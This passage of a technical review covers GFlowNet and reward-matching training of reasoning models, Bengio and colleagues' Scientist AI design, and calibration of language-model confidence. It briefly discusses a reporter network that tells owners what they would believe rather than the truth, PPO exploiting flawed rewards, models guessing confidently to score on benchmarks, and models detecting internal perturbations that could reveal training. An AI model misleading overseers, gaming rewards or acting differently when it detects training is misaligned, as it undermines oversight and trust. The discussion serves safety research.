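For a new question X, the answer Y is unknown, so the sampler generates several chains of reasoning from X alone. The original model then produces an answer after each chain. Averaging those answers approximates the posterior predictive, with chains in place of hypotheses.

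In their simplest experiment, Hu and colleagues asked a language model for a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, so the correct distribution was known. The original model strongly favoured some numbers, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution was 3.37. GFlowNet training cut this to about 0.0001. PPO taught the model to produce valid numbers but left their distribution very uneven, because it rewarded every valid number equally and so did not push the model to produce rare ones more often.

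In another experiment, the models had to replace the missing fourth sentence of five-sentence stories. The GFlowNet's replacements scored 0.184 for similarity to the original sentence, compared with 0.094 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.081 for prompting. The table gives percentage accuracy on two further tasks. The first was to classify sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective, after training on a few labelled examples. The second was to add and subtract a list of numbers with a calculator that accepts only two at a time, so the chain of reasoning has to break the problem into steps. The training problems had three or four numbers.

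| Method | Reviews, 10 labels | Reviews, 20 labels | Reviews, 50 labels | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | – | – | – | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

The GFlowNet's lead on the reviews disappeared at 50 labels. Its lead in arithmetic is large, but accuracy is only an indirect test of sampling. PPO found chains that had high rewards but no valid calculator calls, because the original model, which supplied the rewards, could not distinguish good chains from bad ones. An exact posterior sampler would produce such chains too, in proportion to their rewards. Hu and colleagues credit the GFlowNet's result to matching the whole distribution instead of one peak. The 50 worked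 solutions they placed in its store of training examples may also have kept it close to sensible chains.

Only the random-number test compared the samples with a known target. The method also does not change the model's knowledge, and Hu and colleagues list miscalibration among the problems it does not address. If the original model overestimates the probability of a cracked shaft, a perfect sampler will overestimate it by the same amount.

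### Matching rewards in reasoning models

Later researchers kept the training objective but changed the reward. Developers often improve a reasoning model with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. One common method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Because such methods maximise the reward, a model may settle on one way of solving a problem and lose the others. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, proposed matching a distribution instead. For a problem x and a response y with score r, the target is

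p*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the model before this training, and β sets how much the score counts.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem by algebra 6% of the time and by geometry 3% of the time, and fails otherwise. A correct solution scores 1 and a failure scores 0. With β = 3, the target is 44% algebra, 22% geometry and 33% failure. With β = 15, it is about two thirds algebra and one third geometry, with almost no failures. Algebra is twice as likely as geometry for every β.

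This target is not special to GFlowNets. Many developers already subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As a short derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows, the optimum of that objective has the same form. What differs is the training loss, which in FlowRL is

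L = w × [ log Z_φ(x) + (1/|y|) log π_θ(y | x) − β r̂(x, y) − (1/|y|) log π_ref(y | x) ]²

This is trajectory balance adapted to long responses. Z differs from problem to problem, so a small extra network, φ, estimates it. π_θ is the model being trained, and |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Dividing by |y| keeps the gradients manageable when a response runs to 8,000 tokens. The weight w corrects for responses generated by a slightly older version of the model. The score r̂ is r minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues set β to 15.

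Rescaling the score can give the same response different rewards in different groups, so the target changes. In a group of eight responses, a right answer scores about 3 points higher than a wrong one if one response is right, and 2 points higher if four are.

FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO on average across six mathematics benchmarks, but not on every benchmark. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. When GPT-4o-mini judged how varied the solutions were, FlowRL's score was nearly double that of PPO, the next best.

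### Replacing the learned Z

Liu, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) then examined why FlowRL was hard to train on larger models. In *GFlowRL*, they blame the network that estimates Z. The reasoning model starts with billions of trained parameters and needs only small adjustments, while this network starts from random values and has a few hundred steps to learn. In one FlowRL run, the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps. When they replaced the learned log Z with random noise, average accuracy was 36.19%, compared with 35.61% for the learned version.

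When the responses come from the current model, a wrong value of log Z makes the updates noisier without changing their average direction, which helps explain this result. The error adds the same number to the bracket for every response, and its effects cancel on average because the model can raise the probability of some responses only by lowering that of others. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues describe earlier work that interprets log Z as a baseline in this sense. In FlowRL the cancellation is only approximate, because of the length normalisation and the reused responses. The experiment therefore shows that FlowRL can do without an accurate Z, but not whether the trained model matches its target.

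With a 32-billion-parameter model, however, noise did worse than the learned Z. On the smaller model, a fixed constant gave 25.34%, barely above the 23.02% before training. Noise with a steady average should affect training in much the same way as a constant equal to that average, so either the constant was a bad choice or the results vary widely between training runs.

GFlowRL replaces the learned value with an average over the group of responses that training has already sampled:

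log Ẑ(x) = average of [ β r(x, y) + log π_ref(y | x) − log π_old(y | x) ]

where π_old is the version of the model that wrote the responses. If the model matched its target, every response would give the same number, log Z. In the example with β = 3, an algebra solution gives 3 + log 0.06 − log 0.44, which is 1.0, and a failure gives log 0.91 − log 0.33, also 1.0. Before training, a correct solution gives 3 and a failure gives 0, so the expected average is only 0.27. Strictly speaking, the average estimates the evidence lower bound, which rises to log Z as the model approaches the target. It still works as a baseline, and it needs no extra network.

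The new method also clips extreme values in the loss. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on the same six benchmarks.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 30 billion, sparse | 235 billion, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.02 | 22.68 | 74.52 | 81.29 |
| PPO | 31.98 | 43.26 | – | – |
| GRPO | 32.48 | 38.34 | 75.78 | 82.40 |
| FlowRL | 35.63 | 48.39 | did not converge | did not converge |
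| FlowRL with noise for log Z | 36.19 | 44.73 | – | – |
| GFlowRL | 40.92 | 50.42 | 78.32 | 83.35 |

On the largest sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, GFlowRL gained about two points in 30 training steps, while GRPO gained about one point in 100 steps. This is good evidence that GFlowNet-style training can run on large language models, which was in doubt after FlowRL. It is weaker evidence for the GFlowNet loss itself, because the two methods were not trained toward the same target. Liu and colleagues list a weight of zero for GRPO's penalty for leaving the reference model.

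### How length normalisation changes the target

Liu and colleagues show that if every response has L tokens, the length-normalised loss has the same target as the original loss, but with β multiplied by L. At 1,000 tokens, β = 1 behaves like β = 1,000, and the target gives failures almost no probability. This may be why changing β from 1 to 10 shifted accuracy by no more than about a point.

If the lengths differ, the proportions among correct solutions also change. Suppose the reference model finds each of two correct solutions 4.5% of the time, and one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 2,000. The original target gives them equal shares. The length-normalised target gives the longer one about 81%, although it is no better. With lengths of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, the split would be 44 to 56. Liu and colleagues consider the distortion mild because lengths vary only modestly within a group.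 That is reasonable if the aim is to solve problems, but the distortion matters when the shares are meant to be probabilities. *DISA* (2026), another method for matching reward distributions, states its formal guarantees only for the loss without length normalisation.

### Varied answers and a posterior over truth

Varied, high-reward answers are samples from a posterior only if the reward is a prior times a likelihood. The chains of Hu and colleagues meet this condition, although both factors are probabilities of one piece of text following another. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) trains models towards a target that also meets it, in a narrow sense. The target removes incorrect answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones, so the prior is the reference model and the likelihood is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.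 This gives a posterior over the ways the model would solve a problem, given that it succeeds.

Such a distribution does not represent uncertainty about the answer. If a problem has one correct answer, an algebraic solution and a geometric one both reach it, and having fifty different proofs of a theorem does not make it less certain. The uncertainty that matters for safety is about which explanation is right when several predict different outcomes, and usually no program can check that.

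More variety can also mean a worse forecast. After the vibrating machine had run all day without failing, the engineer's forecast of failure fell to 14%. A sampler that proposed the three causes equally often would look more diverse to a judge, but its forecast would be 37%. The judged diversity of GFlowRL's solutions (3.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.21 for GRPO) therefore does not measure how well GFlowRL represents uncertainty.

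Some researchers use the word "posterior" for targets that are further from Bayes' rule. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GFLOWPO*, search for good prompts with a GFlowNet. They begin with a true posterior, the prior probability of a prompt times the likelihood of the training answers. They then replace the likelihood with the number of training examples the prompt gets right, because the likelihood was only weakly related to accuracy on new examples. If each right answer multiplied a prompt's likelihood by nine compared with a wrong one, a prompt with ten right answers would have about 59,000 times the likelihood of a prompt with five, but only twice the reward under the count. They also keep adding successful prompts to the instructions that define the prior, so the same data count more than once. These departures from Bayes' rule matter little for their purpose, which is to find one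 good prompt, and their method had the highest average accuracy on six text-classification tasks.

*Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes its target as a "reward-induced posterior" over hidden reasoning steps. The reward is a score for answer quality multiplied by a penalty for length. One could read the penalty as a prior that favours simple reasoning, but the quality score is the sum of a correctness score and a rescaled likelihood, and that sum is not the probability of any data.

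Training may also fail to reach a well-chosen target. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute lost variety to the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that reinforcement learning minimises, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes the same objection to FlowRL. This direction, also used in variational inference, only mildly penalises a model for omitting outputs that the target includes. Kruszewski and colleagues used a divergence that penalises omissions more heavily and obtained better coverage of a set of theorems than any earlier method they compared.

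Variety can also fall because a model has improved. According to *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026), wrong answers are usually several times more varied than right ones, as measured by entropy. A model that makes fewer mistakes therefore becomes less varied overall, even if it keeps every correct method. Staying close to the reference model preserves variety only where the reference model has some. In the small-model experiments of *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a strong penalty for moving away from the reference model gave a diversity score of 0.93 on a task where the initial score was already 0.91. On a mathematics task, the same penalty gave a score of 0.10, and the model solved 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% for a method that rehearsed verified solutions.

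### Measuring calibration and match directly

The simplest direct test is to have a model sample from a known distribution. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), language models had to answer 0 or 1 with a stated probability, and the rates of their answers did not follow the requested ones. When the models gave ten outputs at once, the number of 1s varied less than it would by chance. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reviews similar tests and notes that models often fail to match distributions when sampling, even when they can describe them accurately. The probability a model states can therefore differ from the frequency of its sampled answers.

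Training can narrow this gap. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on simple mathematical distributions improved sampling from unfamiliar ones in all four model families tested, 12 models in total. Its two methods were not GFlowNets, and both used known target distributions, which nobody has for competing theories of the world. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made its probabilities less reliable for sampling from a bell curve. A 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned before each sample came closer to the target.

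Liu and colleagues also tested how well each method matched a target distribution, but they used an artificial target with three peaks in 100 dimensions instead of a language model. After 500 steps, GRPO had collapsed onto one peak. FlowRL's samples were nearly uniform, whether it used a learned Z or noise, and GFlowRL spread its samples over the peaks better than the others. These results support their explanation of FlowRL's weakness, but matching three smooth peaks is much easier than learning a distribution over long texts.

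A language model's confidence in an answer can be measured as the share of its sampled answers that agree with it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that ordinary pretraining, which minimises the log score, should make this confidence calibrated on familiar kinds of question, provided that the model can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. The argument does not extend to models trained with reinforcement learning, and the paper predicts that chains of reasoning can also break calibration.

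Reward matching can ruin a model's calibration even when training works perfectly. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, A is correct 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the reference model gives each answer at those rates. Nothing in the question shows which answer is correct. Each answer then earns its average reward, so training multiplies the probability of A by exp(0.6β) and that of B by exp(0.4β). With β = 15, the model answers A about 97% of the time. Its accuracy rises from 52% to 59%, but anyone who treated how often it answers A as its confidence in A would be badly misled. Training on the correct answers with the log score would have left the model at 60% and 40%.

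Hu and colleagues suggested that repeated samples from a GFlowNet could quantify epistemic uncertainty. For this to work, the reward would have to reflect how well each explanation accounts for the evidence, because rewarding correct answers trains the model to favor its best guess.

Testers could check how closely a reasoning model matches its target more directly than they do now. Each text can be built in only one way, so they can calculate the exact probability of any response. If the model matches the original target, the value of β r + log π_ref − log π is the same for every response to a problem, so the spread of this value within a group of responses measures the error. GFlowRL already computes these values during training. Like the subgraph test of da Silva and colleagues, this check would miss any explanation that never appears in a group.

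## Estimating whether a claim is true, not whether people say it

Pretraining scores a language model only on how well it predicts text, so a model can score well by giving a high probability to a false claim that people often repeat. In 1975, for example, medical authors usually blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. If they gave that explanation 80% of the time, a model trained on their writing and perfectly calibrated about text would have given it a probability of 80%. The model would still have been wrong about ulcers, because most come from common painkillers or from a bacterium that researchers identified in the early 1980s.

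Sampling explanations with a GFlowNet does not solve this if the same language model scores them, because the sampler will reproduce that model's errors. Developers can also fine-tune a model on correct answers, but someone has to know those answers, and experts in 1975 would have given the wrong one.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how developers could get a network to report information that it contains and they lack. In their central example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating locks and traps, and it chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The owner sees only the footage and thinks the diamond is safe. A network that predicted this footage accurately would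 probably need to represent the theft and the screen internally, so it would contain the information the owner lacks.

Suppose the developers train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases in which people know the answer. Training could produce a reporter that translates the internal state into plain language, or one that works out what a person watching the footage would say. Both give the same answers whenever people labelled the case correctly, but only the translator gives the right answer in the case of the screen. Adding cases in which the thief had fooled the labellers would make matters worse, because the wrong labels would penalize the translator's correct answers.

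Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered penalising complicated reporters. This backfires if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, because translating its internal state could then take a more complicated program than imitating a human viewer would.

### One claim through the pipeline

In the 2026 design of Bengio and colleagues, a single network, the Predictor, learns about the world and answers questions about it in the same language, with no separate reporter. The training data mark which sentences state facts and which only record what somebody said.

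On 3 March, a technician at the engineer's factory wrote "The shaft is cracked" in the maintenance log about the vibrating machine. Before training, a program rewrites this as "The technician wrote in the maintenance log on 3 March that the shaft is cracked", which is true even if the shaft is intact. The program leaves direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements in their plain form, and turns nearly everything else into a record of who said what, where and when. Bengio and colleagues call this epistemic contextualisation. In one of their examples, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a statement about what the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025.

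The same step handles text that is neither true nor false. "Hello!" becomes a record that someone said hello, and an instruction hidden in a web page becomes a record that someone wrote it. For moral claims, the program records who made them without deciding whether they can be true. The argument for the Predictor's accuracy covers only claims with a definite answer.

Nobody has yet recorded whether the shaft really is cracked, so the design treats this as a latent variable. A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help to explain a record. When the record is of someone making a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. The probability of the log entry then becomes a sum over both possibilities:

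P(entry) = P(cracked) × P(entry | cracked) + P(not cracked) × P(entry | not cracked)

The vibration readings gave a crack a probability of one third. Suppose the technician would write this entry 80% of the time if the shaft were cracked and 10% of the time if it were not. The probability that the shaft is cracked and the technician writes the entry is then 0.27, and the probability that it is not cracked and the technician writes the entry is 0.07. Bayes' rule raises the probability of a crack to 0.80. An ordinary language model only has to estimate the sum of the two terms, which is the probability that the technician writes the entry. Training the Predictor on that sum also adjusts the probabilities used to calculate it, so the Predictor is also trained to judge plain factual statements, even in fields where its data contain few measurements.

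The names and dates in the rewritten records affect how much each record counts. The table shows what would happen if one more record followed the technician's entry.

| Further record | Probability if cracked | Probability if not cracked | Updated probability of a crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second technician inspects the machine and agrees | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| A clerk copies the first entry into a report | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
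| A salesman of new shafts agrees | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

A model that learned only how often people say the shaft is cracked would treat these three records alike. A thousand textbooks that copied their account of ulcers from one another should count as little more evidence than one.

The engineer can now ask the Predictor whether people will say that the shaft is cracked, or whether it is cracked. The Predictor should be able to answer both questions, since Bengio and colleagues argue that the rewriting keeps everything an ordinary language model needs to predict text. It should give a probability of 0.80 that the shaft is cracked.

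If the engineer asks whether the machine will fail tomorrow, the Predictor can answer directly or with the Explainer's help. Suppose the Explainer proposes "the shaft is cracked". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.8, and gives failure a probability of 0.9 if the statement is true and 0.1 if it is false. The overall probability of failure is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With many linked statements there are too many combinations to add up, so the program draws truth values at random from the Predictor's probabilities and averages the results. It can show the engineer the statements it used. Separate code then checks the Predictor's estimate of the harm that releasing the answer could do, and decides whether to release it.

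Conditioning on a record written as plain fact gives it a probability of one, which no later evidence can lower. If a technician invented a sensor reading and the program filed it as a measurement, the system would look for causes of the false reading and could never conclude that it was false. This is why Bengio and colleagues make "somebody said" the default. They also suggest checking the data for suspicious records and withholding answers when the errors might matter. But if the program is stricter about what it files as fact, the system has fewer of the plain facts it needs to learn what "the shaft is cracked" means.

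### From sampled theories to proposed statements

GFlowNets were more central to the February 2025 version of Scientist AI, where they were a leading candidate for training the network that generates theories. A theory's influence on the answer then depends on how often the network generates it.

In the 2026 design, the probabilities come from the Predictor, and the Explainer chooses only which statements to consider. If the Predictor is coherent, that choice does not change the forecast. For example, if the Explainer proposes only "the mount is loose" for the engineer's original readings, the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.42. It gives failure a probability of 0.1 if the mount is loose and 0.56 if it is not. The weighted average is 0.37, which is the correct forecast even though no statement mentioned a crack. A sampler that left out the crack would have forecast 0.1.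 This advantage depends on the Predictor having learned the 0.56, which already allows for a crack. If it has not, asking about the mount will not reveal the mistake.

The 2026 paper refers to GFlowNets only through citations. Bengio and colleagues cite the causal-graph sampler of Deleu and colleagues as an early implementation of one part of the design, and compare the Explainer's statements to chains of thought, including those of Hu and colleagues. They set requirements without specifying the algorithms. The rewriting program must separate facts from claims, but they do not describe how it would do this for millions of documents. The training objective must reach its minimum only at the Bayesian posterior, but they do not commit to a particular objective or say how to train the Explainer, so someone could still use a GFlowNet to train it.

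They rule out building the Predictor from an existing language model because the Predictor must train only on rewritten data. A competitive version would therefore be expensive. As a less demanding experiment, they suggest fine-tuning an existing model on rewritten data and comparing its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models.

### Do true explanations compress the data better?

Naming a variable "the shaft is cracked" does not ensure that the network will use it to represent cracked shafts. Bengio and colleagues rely on an argument about compression. A single crack can explain the technician's entry, the vibration readings, a complaint about noise and the invoice for a new shaft, whereas a model that contained only what people say would have to account for each separately. Because the prior favours short explanations, those that refer to facts should receive most of the posterior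 probability. Bengio and colleagues present this as an assumption that researchers should test, and two sets of experiments on ordinary language models provide relevant evidence.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, examined why language models often develop an internal signal that separates true statements from false ones. They trained small transformers on strings that each contained two claims, such as "the capital of France is Paris". In most strings both claims were correct, and in the rest both answers were random. A network can predict the second claim better if it uses the first to detect whether the string is reliable. With many possible answers, this reduces its prediction loss by close to one bit per string if half the strings are reliable, and by about 0.08 bits if 99% are. The networks memorised the facts quickly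 and developed the truth signal more slowly.

Falsehoods also cluster in real text, though only mildly. In a collection of annotated news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that about 2.1% of the events that annotators could classify with certainty had not happened. Two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as they would by chance. Tracking whether a source is reliable can therefore help a language model predict text somewhat better.

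In the artificial data, however, the "true" answer is simply the one that appears most often with each subject. A network trained on the medical literature of 1975 could learn the same signal and mark the bacterial explanation of ulcers as false.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how models learn when true and false answers are equally common. The training text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some versions the errors were random. In others, one false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. If compression favours truth, a network should assign less probability to random errors, because it has to memorise them one by one. A consistent false rule should do about as well as the correct one, because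 it is about as short.

The main measure is the probability the network gives to the correct answer, divided by the total probability it gives to that answer and every wrong answer the error generator could have produced. A network that only copies the frequencies in its data scores 50%. The last column of the table includes only problems whose correct and false solutions have the same length.

| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against one false rule | Same, equal length |
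|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

Only the largest of these networks gave the correct answer more probability than random errors, at 59.0%. The figure was 59.4% on a second set of texts from a different generator. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct answer had no advantage at any network size. Most of the shortfall below 50% in that column is because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. The very low figures for small networks with random errors are also misleading. In a related test, a network with 3.5 million parameters that had never seen an error still gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers.

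Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with just one wrong answer. On that test, the correct answer won 87.4% of the time in the largest network, but the test makes the preference for truth look much stronger than it is. If half the training answers to a problem are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten errors, a network that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error 5%. The correct answer then wins every comparison, even though the network has no preference for it.

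Krestnikov set out to show that compression causes the advantage over random errors but withdrew that claim. One experiment used false rules of different lengths, storing 1, 4, 16 or 64 arbitrary constants. If longer rules were harder to learn and therefore lost probability, the correct answer's share should have risen with the number of constants. Instead, it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% in the network with 86 million parameters. The 55.6% is also an unexplained exception to the main result, because a single false rule produced those errors and the correct answer still had a slight advantage.

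Whether the network could predict which error would appear mattered more. In networks with 474 million parameters, the correct answer received 54.9% of the probability when the errors were random and 43.4% when one digit of the problem determined the error. Even then, the correct answer was more probable than the particular error in the training data, with 65.1% of their combined probability. The lower overall share may mean that the network had become less sure of the correct answer, or that it had moved towards the false system as a whole, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The pattern persisted in networks with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

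The network also usually gave the false solution a higher probability when a consistent false rule was more common than the correct one. It did so in 72% of pairs when the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when the false rule supplied 80%.

A Bayesian would expect this of a text predictor. If half the solutions in a set of texts are wrong in a predictable way, a calibrated predictor should give a 50% chance that the next solution will be wrong in that way. These networks had no information about who wrote each solution, no statements marked as facts and no truth variable, so the experiments do not test the Scientist AI design itself. They do show that training a network to predict text does not, in general, make it favour correct answers, and Bengio and colleagues would agree.

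The result is more of a problem for the compression argument, because compression gives no grounds for choosing between a false system and the true one when both are equally regular and the rest of the data do not contradict the false one. The Scientist AI design therefore needs other data that contradict false systems. Such data eventually contradicted the stress theory of ulcers, when doctors found bacteria in stomach tissue samples and cured patients with antibiotics. Krestnikov's main datasets offered little opportunity for such contradictions because each solution stood alone. In a variant with chained verification, the correct solution won more comparisons against the consistent false rule, but Krestnikov did not measure the correct solution's share of the total probability.

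Small networks may also miss contradictions that larger ones would detect. Even the networks with billions of parameters were trained on fewer than half of the texts in their training sets, and a production model has far more data and computation. But the experiments used mathematics, where every problem has an answer that a computer can check. Training data on history or politics would include false accounts whose authors had worked hard to make them consistent, and much less evidence against them.

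### What "true" comes to mean

Even with good data, the network could learn a meaning of "true" that differs from ours. Suppose it uses "the shaft is cracked" to represent "a competent technician would conclude that the shaft is cracked". This variable predicts log entries at least as well as the state of the shaft does, because technicians write down what they conclude. The answers would look factual, but the network would be predicting a person's conclusions, like the reporter that imitates a human watching the footage.

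Bengio and colleagues reply that a statement's meaning depends on everything it has to explain. "The shaft is cracked" must fit with paraphrases and translations of the same claim, with claims that contradict it, and with measurements of the shaft. The same words also appear inside the records of what people said. One shared meaning therefore takes less information to store than two, and a hidden second meaning would have to predict the data better by enough to make up for its extra length. The Explainer must also give its reasons in ordinary language, and the Predictor assigns each of them a probability. If the reasons do not support the conclusion, these probabilities will be inconsistent, and training penalises the inconsistency.

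This is a good reply to the worry that the network might attach some arbitrary meaning to a sentence. It is a weaker reply to the worry that the network might take the sentence to mean "a competent technician would conclude this", because that meaning survives translation and rarely leads to contradictions. It can be separated from the real meaning only by cases in which competent technicians were wrong, such as when they passed a shaft as sound and it broke the next day. A factory has plenty of these cases, but the owner of the vault has none if nobody ever opens the door. A penalty on length favours the real meaning only if it is the shorter one, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu gave reasons to doubt.

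Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to remain uncertain between possible meanings when the data don't settle which is right. If it gives equal weight to one reading under which the diamond is 1% likely to be in the vault and another under which it is 99% likely, it would answer 50%, which is enough to send the owner to look. This would be an advantage over a reporter that settles on one reading, but they are assuming that the Predictor will learn to do this. They propose testing that assumption by asking about the same claim in its plain and "somebody said" forms, and by checking for consistency across paraphrases and contradictions, as researchers already do with current models.

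They acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The network could contain information it cannot express as statements, and some process in its weights could produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They argue that their safety guarantee does not depend on a full solution, because serious harm would require coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare among the predictors that training could produce.

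### What LawZero has built

There was little experimental evidence about the design as of late November 2026, when LawZero's research page listed three publications and no trained Predictor. Two of the publications, the February 2025 paper and a non-technical overview, describe the idea. The third reports experiments on existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed one sentence, the researchers either masked some of its internal activity, as dropout does, or added random noise to that activity. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because a model that can detect dropout might be able to tell when it is in training, but the experiments did not test whether a Predictor's probabilities would track the truth.

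The safety case has no experiments of its own. Bengio and colleagues leave it to future work to test the rewriting step and their assumptions about meaning, and to find an efficient way to approximate the posterior.

LawZero's funding has grown much faster than its published results. In August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. By then it had raised more than US$35 million, up from US$30 million at its launch that June, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced a joint commitment from Canada and Germany of up to C$300 million.

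An informative early experiment would cost only a small part of that money. Researchers could rewrite the medical literature from before 1980, train a modest Predictor on it, and ask it about ulcers. If the design works, the Predictor should assign a lower probability to the claim that stress causes ulcers than to the claim that doctors would say so, though researchers could not expect it to discover the bacterium.

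## Getting a model to report its uncertainty accurately

Suppose an engineer calculates from her readings that a machine has a 37% chance of failing tomorrow. If she tells the foreman that it "could well fail", he may take that to mean 70% and stop the production line. The probability she computed, the confidence she expressed and the belief he formed can all differ, so an AI system with an accurate posterior can still misinform its users.

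How confidently a language model words an answer often has little to do with the probability it assigns to that answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the correct date is in autumn. The different answers suggest that the model had spread its probability over many dates, but each answer on its own looked like a fact.

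### Three ways to read a language model's uncertainty

The most direct method is to read the token probabilities from which the model samples its answer. Pretraining minimises the log score, so these probabilities can be very accurate. According to Kalai and colleagues, pretrained models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as GPT-4 was before reinforcement learning made it less so. On open questions, however, the probability is for a particular wording rather than for the claim it expresses. "The shaft is cracked" and "there is a crack in the shaft" make the same claim but split its probability, so each looks less likely than the claim itself.

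A reasoning model's chain of thought has usually settled on an answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens get a high probability even when the reasoning was weak. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) reports a calibration error of 36% for token probabilities on a question-answering task. But the same probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method tested. Many companies don't release token probabilities, so outsiders often can't use them.

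Another method is to sample several answers and count how many agree. If 14 out of 20 name the shaft as the cause, the confidence is 70%. The wording can vary as long as a program can tell which answers mean the same thing. However, sampling 20 answers takes 20 times the computation, and the method misses any error the model makes consistently. A model trained on the medical literature of 1975 might attribute ulcers to stress in all 20 answers. Training that rewards correct answers can also make the counts misleading. In the earlier example, it led a model to give an answer 97% of the time when that answer had only a 60% probability of being correct.

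The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which anyone can do with any model and almost any question. But the number is also generated text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how confident people sound but not how reliable they are. This is a fair description of pretraining, although later training can tie the number to outcomes.

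All of these methods assume that the model has a single probability to read. However, *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, notes that a language model's predictions can depend on the order of the examples in its prompt. A Bayesian who considered the order irrelevant would make the same prediction whatever the order.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

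Some errors come from pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them, and Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear only once in its training data. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. A finished product need not make these errors, because developers could train it to answer "I don't know" instead.

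The usual tests discourage models from admitting uncertainty. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores 0.01 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. Developers who select models by these scores will favor models that guess.

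Human preferences can have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained on their ratings learns to score confident, fluent answers higher, which in turn trains the language model to produce them.

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence threshold t in the instructions to each test. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is

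p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. A model that answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold does best at every threshold, so testers can vary t and see whether the model's behaviour follows.

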